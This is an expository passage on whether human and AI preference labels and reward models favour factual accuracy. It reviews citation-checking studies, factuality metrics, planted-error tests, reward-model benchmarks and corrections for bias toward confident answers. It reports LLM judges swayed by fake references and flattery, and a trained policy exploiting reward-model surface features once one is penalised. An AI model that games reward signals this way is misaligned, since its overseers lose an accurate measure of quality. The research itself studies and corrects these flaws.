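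Incorrect past years also did more damage than impossible future ones for every judge. A judge looking for errors should find a paper from the future more suspicious. Perhaps the judges remembered some of the real dates, or the random years made the papers look outdated. The SciArena results offer little support for the second explanation, since none of the judges significantly preferred newer citations there. The experiment doesn't show which features of the references the judges used, and Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges relied on the citations' validity.

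While these tests damaged existing references, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, added fake ones to answers without improving their substance. They counted how often a judge switched to the answer with fake references, and called this tendency *authority bias*. The kinds of changes they tested swayed both people and LLM judges, to varying degrees. Chen and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit such biases to make an LLM judge favour a weaker answer.

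The two sets of findings are consistent if LLM judges reward references that look right. An answer loses support when the title in its reference is shuffled, but may gain some from an invented reference in the correct format. Neither study tested a case like the mis-sourced knuckle answer, which cites a real paper with the correct title, year and address. A judge would need to know what the paper is about to see the problem.

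The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' choices 65.1% of the time, while a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. o3 is no longer among the leading models, and stronger ones may judge references better.

### What to ask raters about citations

Hou and colleagues point out that many labelling projects don't specify how raters should judge an answer, especially when the raters are experts. They recommend clear criteria for citations and tools that show raters the relevant passages. The evidence suggests some specific questions that raters could answer before they choose between two answers:

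- **Does the source support the claim?** Raters should be able to choose "fully", "partly", "not at all" or "contradicts it". An irrelevant citation should earn no credit, and a contradicting one should count against the answer.
- **Which passage supports it?** Having to mark the passage makes it harder to approve a source without opening it.
- **Is the source reliable, and does it represent the wider evidence?** This addresses the Red Bull problem and the cherry-picking that worried Nakano and colleagues. Raters would need to search beyond the passages that the model selected.
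- **Which important claims have no source?** Otherwise an answer could cite three trivial facts and leave its main claim unsupported.
- **Is there anything you can't judge?** When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community, they didn't know enough about the subject to assess 17 of them. Raters in that position should be able to say so instead of guessing.

Developers should store these answers separately from the overall choice, which doesn't show whether a rater opened the sources. Raters should also record whether they think the answer they are rating is true, since a supporting citation doesn't establish that.

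Answering these questions takes time, especially for every claim. Developers could reserve them for the claims that matter most to the answer, or for pairs where the two answers disagree. They could also give LLM judges the text of the cited pages, as Hou and colleagues suggest. Both arena teams already gave language models this text to classify citations, although the models that voted on whole answers in Hou and colleagues' study did not receive it.

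Telling raters to check citations may not be enough. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the errors in assertive texts, even though they had been told to look facts up. Developers can test whether raters check citations by replacing the correct reference with an irrelevant one in a small share of comparisons. If a rater keeps marking the irrelevant references as supporting the claim, developers shouldn't use that rater's labels as evidence that a citation supports a claim.

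## Measuring how well preference data track facts

Developers of existing preference datasets can't go back and ask the raters to consult the sources, but they can still find out how often raters chose the more accurate answer. They can check the claims in both answers, plant errors and see whether raters notice them, collect ratings for correctness separately from the overall choice, or test reward models on questions with known answers. These methods can lead to quite different conclusions about the same labels.

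### Splitting answers into claims

Long answers are rarely entirely true or entirely false, so researchers usually split them into short claims and check each one. An answer's *factuality score* measures how many of its claims the evidence supports. A pair's *factuality gap* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the average gap across a dataset is positive, the chosen answers were more accurate on average, though raters may not have chosen them for their accuracy.

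Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and tested it on biographies. A language model breaks a biography into "atomic" facts, each with one piece of information. The system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a model labels each fact as supported by them or not. The score is the share of supported facts.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses web searches instead of Wikipedia:

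1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. In the hedged knuckle answer, "they were small" becomes "the studies of knuckle cracking and arthritis were small".
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It searches for each remaining fact, several times if necessary, and decides whether the results support it.

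VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only checkable claims, so it leaves out advice and opinions. The extraction model reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so the claims it writes make sense alone from the start. The system then searches the web for each claim, and a model decides whether the results support it.

None of these methods is designed to measure how much doubt an answer expresses. When a model extracts the claims from an answer, it may drop "Probably not, I think" or turn it into the flat statement that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis. A confident error and a hedged one can therefore lower an answer's score by the same amount. The methods also depend on their search results. If those repeat the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the popular answer's claim will count as supported.

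### How the formula can decide the winner

The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. An answer can get perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a form of recall, which depends on a target number of supported claims, K:

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

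Suppose a short answer makes 4 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 12, of which 9 are supported.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 4 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall with a target of 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| F1 with a target of 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| F1 with a target of 5 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

If a rater chose the long answer, the factuality gap is −0.25 by precision and +0.25 by F1 with a target of 10, so the same label looks like a preference for errors by the first measure and for facts by the second. The short answer scores higher on F1 with any target up to 5, and the long one scores higher from 6 upwards. The right measure depends on what the answer is for. Three unsupported claims might be tolerable in an overview of a city's history, but not in instructions for taking a medicine.

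These scores all give every claim the same weight. If the popular knuckle answer added nine correct facts about the anatomy of the hand to its claim about arthritis, its precision would be 0.90, even though it would still be wrong about arthritis. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports VeriScore results with and without a relevance filter. Such a filter could remove the anatomy facts, but it wouldn't make a wrong main claim count for more than a wrong date.

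An unsupported claim may still be true, because a search can miss the page that supports it. If one of the long answer's three unsupported claims is correct, the answer's precision rises from 0.75 to 0.83. These errors probably lower the scores of answers with specialist knowledge most, because a web search is less likely to find support for an obscure fact. A dataset in which experts chose the more specialised answers could then have a negative factuality gap even if the experts were right.

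### Whether raters notice planted errors

Researchers can avoid judging every claim by creating pairs in which they know which answer is worse. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer of each pair and tried not to change the style. They also corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

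Three non-expert annotators judged every pair, and 18% of their judgements were ties. In the rest, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time, so they identified the accurate answer in only about 63% of all judgements. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 77 to 23 correspond to a score about 1.2 points higher for the accurate answer.

That lead would probably be smaller in ordinary preference data. Both answers came from the same model and had a similar style, so raters had little besides accuracy to compare. Rosset and colleagues' raters chose good forum answers over ChatGPT answers with planted errors only 61.0% of the time. The two studies used different questions and raters, but we would expect a lower figure if people also liked ChatGPT's style.

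The planted errors may not resemble models' own mistakes. Changing a date leaves the rest of an answer intact, whereas a model that misunderstands a question may build a whole argument on the mistake. Findeis and colleagues also describe the altered answer only as "likely" to be less accurate, since they didn't check all the other claims. Even so, the study is a more direct measure of whether raters can detect errors than a factuality gap is, because the researchers decided which answer got the errors.

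### What search tools did for LLM judges

Findeis and colleagues also built a judge that could look things up. A language model first decides whether fact-checking the answers would help. If so, the system splits them into claims and checks each one with up to three web searches, much as SAFE does. It leaves out SAFE's relevance check because even an off-topic error counts against an answer. A model then reads the results for both answers and chooses the better answer.

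The benefit depended heavily on the instructions the judge had before it got the tool. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the answer without planted errors.

| Instructions to the judge | Without search | With the fact-checking system |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Write your own answer first, then compare in detail | 78% | 80% |

More detailed instructions alone added 15 points, almost as much as the whole fact-checking system. Writing its own answer may have led the model to recall facts to compare with the two texts. This should work best on familiar subjects like the Leaning Tower, and search should matter more when the model can't answer correctly on its own. With only 100 pairs, the difference between 78% and 80% is about two pairs and could be due to chance, as could the best judge's lead over the human annotators.

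When Findeis and colleagues only switched on GPT-4o's search and code tools, the model did no better, and with the detailed instructions it often failed to give its verdict in a usable format. The fact-checking system can also choose badly when accuracy isn't the main issue. In some cases where it should have preferred the response that refused a dangerous request, it checked the facts and chose the more accurate answer. But it lost less than 2 points overall on general comparisons outside its intended subjects.

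The system relies on a language model to interpret the search results and does not separately check whether the pages are reliable. Newer models may interpret the results better than GPT-4o.

### Separate ratings for correctness

Raters can also score correctness by itself. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, people rated each answer's correctness separately from its helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave an overall score, according to Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*.

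The overall scores turned out to be inconsistent, so researchers at the company Argilla replaced them with the average of the four ratings, which makes truthfulness a quarter of the score. In their version, the chosen answer is the one with the highest average. In an invented example, one answer gets 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 4 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, an average of 4.0. A second gets 3, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 3.75. The first answer wins although it is much less truthful. Developers can find and remove such pairs only if they kept the four ratings as well as the winner.

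When people choose the better answer overall, no formula sets how much correctness counts. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. Researchers can estimate the weight of correctness in other datasets by checking how often the answer with the higher correctness rating wins. But a strong link wouldn't prove that raters chose answers because they were correct, since someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, including correctness. To avoid this, one group should look up the facts and rate correctness, and a different group should make the overall choice.

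NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), takes some of these precautions. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people. Raters for science questions needed a relevant degree. All raters wrote a short justification for each choice, and they were encouraged to check claims online but were not allowed to use language models. Researchers could use the justifications to count how often raters mentioned a factual error, although a rater may think of a reason only after choosing.

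Wang and colleagues report agreement between raters of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they kept only the three judgements that agreed most for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure therefore overstates how much raters would agree without this selection. It also doesn't measure truth, since raters can make the same mistake.

Using GPT-4 is cheaper than hiring thousands of people, but it makes the labels depend on GPT-4's knowledge and preferences. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. If GPT-4 has learned a false claim, it can give full marks for truthfulness to an answer that repeats the claim, and the separate truthfulness rating then won't reveal the error.

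### Testing reward models on facts

Benchmarks can also test whether reward models favour accurate answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one, RM-Bench, in which a reward model has to score an answer from GPT-4o above a copy with planted errors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by giving the reward model four answers, only one of them accurate, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

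The Factuality part of their benchmark has 475 questions from people's real conversations with chatbots. Nine language models wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to include subtle errors. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the question if it disagreed with GPT-4o, which removed about 30% of the questions. The researchers spot-checked the results, but they checked every question in the mathematics part by hand.

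| Judge or reward model | Factuality score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen2.5 72B | 87.2% | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | Malik and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | Malik and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | Yue and colleagues |
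| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with learned guidance | 84.4% | Yue and colleagues |

The last two scores are from 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model study 100 labelled questions from each part of the benchmark and write guidance for the judge, then tested the judge on the remaining questions. The guidance raised the judge's Factuality score by 15 points. Much stronger models than those in the table now exist, but *VERA* (2026), published in October, still lists the 2025 results for reference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

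The scores are useful for choosing a reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. Of the six parts of RewardBench 2, Factuality best predicted how well a reward model did at this task.

The truth labels are harder to trust. GPT-4o and Claude may both label the same false claim as true, and the test will then count a reward model's correct judgement as an error. Discarding the cases where the two disagree removes many errors made by only one of them, but probably also some of the hardest questions. The remaining test measures how well a reward model agrees with the labels that GPT-4o and Claude share.

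Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the accurate answer in every question that the team kept, but it scored only 73.3% when the team later tested it as a general judge. It may have looked for accuracy when asked for accuracy, but given weight to other qualities when asked for the best answer. It may also be inconsistent between attempts, or have lost points by giving several answers the same rating. A judge that can identify the accurate answer won't necessarily favour it in its preference labels.

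Model-made labels could also distort comparisons between training datasets. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on the Tulu collection of preference labels scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on Factuality than those trained on the Skywork collection, across five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o supplied the Tulu labels and also helped decide which benchmark answers were accurate, so some of the advantage may come from learning GPT-4o's judgements, including its mistakes. The Tulu collection was also more than three times as large, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain reflects a better ability to identify accurate answers. The same doubt applies to the guidance that Yue and colleagues' judge used, because it came from 100 questions with the benchmark's own labels.

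Malik and colleagues also found that reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors rather than errors a model had been asked to make. A little over half of the benchmark's final questions use requested errors, which are easier to detect. Scores on this benchmark, and on any test that relies on requested errors, may therefore overstate how well a reward model detects the mistakes models normally make.

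### Auditing a preference dataset

A developer can combine these measurements to find out whether a preference dataset favours facts:

1. **Find out how far simple features predict the labels.** Hauptvogel and colleagues found that picking the longer answer matched the human choice in 70% of the pairs they could compare in MT-Bench, a small dataset labelled mostly by graduate students. In HH-RLHF, a large set of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic, it matched only 52%. If length predicts 70% of choices and accuracy predicts 60%, a reward model could learn a good deal about length before it learns much about facts.

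2. **Draw a random sample from each subject.** An average over cooking and medicine could hide a serious problem in medicine. To estimate how often raters chose the more accurate answer, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way, a developer needs about 385 pairs in which the answers differ in accuracy. If 40% of pairs show no difference, that means checking about 640.

3. **Check the claims without knowing which answer won.** An automatic method can do the first pass, but people with access to sources should recheck every "unsupported" verdict. They should also mark each answer's main claim and judge it separately.

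4. **Report several results.** These should include the gap in precision, the gap in F1 for more than one target, and how often the chosen answer had the more accurate main claim. An average gap can mislead. If the chosen answer is better by 0.05 in 80 pairs and worse by 0.20 in the other 20, the average gap is zero. Developers should also report how often both main claims were false, because a positive gap can exist between two bad answers.

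5. **Separate accuracy from style.** The developer can fit the choices with the formula used for style control, where F is an answer's factuality score, L its length and T its assertiveness, as rated by people who don't know which answer won:

   P(a beats b) = σ(w₁[F(a) − F(b)] + w₂[L(a) − L(b)] + w₃[T(a) − T(b)])

If w₁ is 2, an answer with precision 0.25 higher has a 62% chance of being preferred to an equally long and assertive one. If w₁ is close to zero, the labels contain little preference for accuracy after accounting for length and assertiveness.

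6. **Plant errors in some new comparisons.** The weights in step 5 come from correlations, so they can't show what raters would have done if an answer had been less accurate. Showing similar raters the same answers with and without errors can. The test should include natural errors from models as well as changed names and dates.

7. **Look for wrong labels, and let experts decide.** Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 labels their method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a real problem. Models are less reliable at making the final decision. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 pairs from HH-RLHF's test data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of these, and all three on only 38. A developer who let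 one model correct the labels would be replacing the raters' mistakes with that model's opinions, so someone who knows the subject should check the sources before changing a label.

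## How reward models acquire a preference for confidence, and how it can be removed

An audit shows what raters favoured, but a reward model trained on their labels can favour confidence more strongly than they did. Zhou and colleagues' reward scores for short openings suggested such a gap, and simple arithmetic shows how it can arise.

### How a reward model can exceed its raters' bias

Suppose raters can tell true answers from false ones to some degree and care about the difference, and also slightly like a confident tone. Let t be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let c be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. The raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

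P(a beats b) = σ(α[t(a) − t(b)] + γ[c(a) − c(b)])

Here α is the weight raters give to truth and γ the weight they give to confidence. With α = 1, raters prefer a true answer to an equally confident false one 73% of the time. With γ = 0.2, they prefer a confident version of a claim to a hedged one 55% of the time.

Now train a reward model that can detect tone but can't tell true from false. It can only give each answer a score of w × c, so training looks for the w that best fits the raters' choices. Suppose 80% of the confident answers in the data are true, compared with 50% of the hedged ones. The difference, 0.3, is the slope of truth on confidence, ρ. When raters compare a confident answer with a hedged one, they give the confident answer γ points for its tone and, on average, another αρ points because it is more often true. The model can't separate the two, so it credits both to confidence:

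w ≈ γ + αρ = 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

With this weight, the model predicts that a confident answer beats a hedged one 62% of the time. That is about right for its training data but too high when both answers make the same claim, because raters would then choose the confident one only 55% of the time. Even if raters don't care about tone at all (γ = 0), the model learns a weight of 0.3 on confidence. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the weight on confidence includes the effect of a variable missing from the model's inputs.

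The result depends on several assumptions:

- Raters must be able to detect truth. If they can't, α is zero and the model only copies their liking for confidence.
- Confident answers must be true more often than hedged ones in the data. If hedged answers were true more often, ρ would be negative and the model would end up less biased than its raters.
- The model must be unable to detect truth. If it can detect some of it, ρ covers only the part it misses, which is the difference in truth between confident and hedged answers that look equally true to the model.
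- Truth and confidence must add up in the raters' judgement, and the calculation treats σ as a straight line. An exact calculation with the same numbers, assuming that the two answers are right or wrong independently, gives 0.46 instead of 0.5, and 0.28 instead of 0.3.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because a weight of 0.5 on confidence is what best fits the raters' choices. Hiring more careful raters can increase that weight. If they give truth twice the weight (α = 2), the model's weight on confidence rises to 0.8. Developers can instead add data in which confidence and truth don't go together, help the model detect truth, or correct its scores afterwards.

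### Confidence scores attached to identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on answers that differed only in a confidence score at the end. They used pairs of answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were drawn at random from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3.

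The researchers tested ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO, a model trained by direct preference optimization that can also score answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence scores, both models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or worse of its original pair. When the researchers gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

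It is reasonable to prefer "Confidence: 9" on a good answer, so the problem is how the models scored the worse answers. Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models rarely contain stated confidence scores. The models therefore probably didn't learn this preference from raters choosing between such scores. It may have carried over from a preference for confident wording, or from a more general association between high ratings and good answers.

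Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for updating the policy. The one called *PPO-M* retrains the reward model. Each answer in the training data gets a high-confidence copy and a low-confidence copy, and the loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

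This loss is small when the model prefers high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. After retraining with this loss, the reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers, and it ranked answers that had no confidence scores about as well as before.

*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone and changes how developers calculate the reward. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts that score:

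reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the policy states 90% confidence, and 1.4 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only if the answer scores above average.

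Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true, which Leng and colleagues count as an advantage, but both therefore use the raters' approval in place of truth. If raters chose the popular knuckle answer over the hedged one, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour "Confidence: 9" on the false answer. PPO-C also compares scores across questions, although the labels determine only the differences in score between answers to the same question. If all the answers to a hard question score below average, PPO-C rewards low confidence even on the correct one.

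Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on six sets of questions. To measure *expected calibration error* (ECE), they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. They also reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The table shows Llama3-8B's results when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

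| Test | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO-M | AUC, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 83.9% | 80.3% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3% | 12.1% | 4.6% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5% | 39.9% | 34.9% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Object counting | 50.8% | 47.9% | 44.1% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
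| Professional knowledge | 40.8% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error on every test, but AUC improved much less. A model that is right 77% of the time and states 77% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C reduced calibration error by almost 8 points, while its AUC fell to slightly below chance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from lower confidence overall rather than lower confidence in wrong answers specifically.

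A control run shows that the correction mattered, not just the request for confidence scores. When Leng and colleagues asked for scores during training but kept the uncorrected reward model, calibration error was higher than with ordinary PPO on five of the six tests. The corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

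Both methods address only confidence stated as a number. PPO-C removes the line "Confidence: 9" before scoring, but if the rest of the answer contains "there is no doubt whatsoever", the reward model scores those words as it did before.

### Reward models and people on the same altered answers

Leng and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their altered answers, so their test can't show whether the reward models favoured confidence more than raters do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Two of these are close to confidence, because jargon can make an answer sound expert and a vague answer such as "exercise supports health" is hard to prove wrong.

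For each feature, the researchers took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that both texts would carry any other traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference labels called Skywork.

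On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs. A reward model that learned people's preferences exactly could disagree about as often, so this figure is not strong evidence that the models enlarged people's bias. If 55% of people prefer the longer answer in every pair, the majority of three people would pick it about 57% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the longer answer 0.2 points higher in every pair, so it would always pick the longer answer and disagree with the majority in about 43% of pairs.

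Jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence, because reward models disagreed with people about them more than 50% of the time. A model that copied people's average preference wouldn't disagree with them more often than it agreed. Exact copying can exaggerate a preference in this kind of test but can't reverse it, and the correlations show a reversal. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), but reward models were more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

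Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the experiment, where the answers differed in little besides jargon, people liked it less than the training labels would suggest. The derivation predicts this gap if jargon usually comes with something else that raters value, such as a knowledgeable author. But the people in the experiment had not labelled the training data, so a difference in taste could also explain the gap.

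LLM judges had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it no more often than people did.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is always rejected. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The added pairs lower ρ in the derivation, because the feature now appears more often in worse answers.

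| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The method failed for flattery and lists because the reward models already favoured flattery less often than people did and lists about as often, so further training made them favour both too rarely. In every added pair, the response with the feature loses, so the pairs don't indicate how much of the preference the model should keep.

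A developer who used this method for confidence would write confident versions of rejected answers. With enough of them, the reward model could learn to penalise confidence itself, even in a plain, correct "No" to the knuckle question. PPO-M avoids this by also including pairs in which high confidence wins. A developer could do the same with wording by pairing confident and hedged versions of each answer and choosing the winner by whether the answer is true, but someone would have to check the answers.

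### The right order for hedged answers

With known answers, researchers can test hedging directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers. They wrote each answer plainly ("The answer is…") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). A good reward model, they argue, should rank the versions in this order:

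correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

Over many questions, this order can encourage honest doubt, although judging a hedge by whether the answer turned out to be right seems unfair to someone who was honestly unsure and happened to be correct. Suppose hedging lowers the reward for a correct answer by x points and raises the reward for a wrong answer by y points. If the policy has a chance p of being right, hedging raises its expected reward when (1 − p) × y is greater than p × x. If x and y are equal, this is true whenever the policy is more likely to be wrong than right.

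In nineteen of the twenty combinations of model and question set, the reward models got the end of this order wrong, preferring unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. In the formula above, y was therefore usually negative, so hedging would lower the reward no matter how unsure the policy was.

The models sometimes preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one. When Fein and colleagues hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best on RewardBench 2, picked the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time on school mathematics and 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

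These results don't show that the reward models are more biased than their raters, because nobody asked people to judge the same pairs. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, a small but constant penalty for hedges can make the unhedged version of an answer win almost every time. The fall in accuracy is harder to explain with a small penalty, because the penalty had to outweigh the model's preference for the correct answer.

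### Removing a direction from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues then removed the bias without retraining. As a language model processes a text, it represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. A reward model's last layer takes a weighted sum of these to produce the score. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers and for plain answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the averages. This difference is a direction, d, along which hedged and plain answers separate. They then subtracted that direction from the activations, h, of every answer:

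new h = h − k × (d · h) × d

Here d · h measures how strongly the model represents the answer as hedged, and k is the strength of the correction, with 1 meaning full removal. If the last layer deducts 3 points for each unit of hedging and an answer measures 2 units, full removal restores 6 points. It also removes anything else the model represents along the same direction, which does harm if any of it is useful.

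Fein and colleagues ran a separate test with labels of low, medium or high confidence, based on Leng and colleagues' experiment. They used words rather than numbers because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a scale, which could also have affected Leng and colleagues' results. For each correct answer, they recorded which label the reward model preferred, then measured how strongly this preference correlated with the model's ability to pick the correct answer to that question. The table shows this correlation before and after they removed the label directions, and the hedging penalty before and after they removed the hedging direction.

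| Reward model | Hedging penalty, before | Hedging penalty, after | Label correlation, before | Label correlation, half removal | Label correlation, full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
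| DeBERTa (an older model) | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

After the removal, the penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared in every model. On MMLU, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one almost every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time on questions it got right, but only 33.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. The old preference for plain answers had hidden this signal of the model's own accuracy. However, the expected order places plain correct answers above hedged correct ones, and the model no longer ranked them that way nearly every time.

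The results for confidence labels are less consistent. Full removal doubled the correlation in the Qwen-based 8B model but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models. The Llama-based models already had the highest correlations, so their preference for high confidence partly reflected accuracy, and full removal took away that useful part too. Half removal avoided this. A developer therefore has to use questions with known answers to choose how much of the preference to remove from each model.

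Correcting the hedging penalty hardly affected general performance, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction also worked on ordinary answers that didn't contain the exact phrase used to build it. In 257 pairs where it changed the winner, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed by the new winners at 3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the old winners.

The same method failed for agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreement from the Qwen-based 8B model, it endorsed wrong suggestions from users less often on one set of questions (16.0% instead of 36.5%). But it also followed correct suggestions less often on questions it had got wrong (16.8% instead of 57.0%). Agreement and useful information seem to share a direction in the model, so removing one also removes the other.

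### How a correction can move the problem elsewhere

Even a correction that works on the reward model can cause problems when developers train a policy on the corrected model. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues describe how a policy that can no longer earn reward through one surface feature may exploit another instead. They call this *reward bias substitution*, and it can happen because surface features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and each is a partial guide to quality.

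To demonstrate it, they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the reward, and repeated each setting four times. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
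| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence (correct against wrong answers) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

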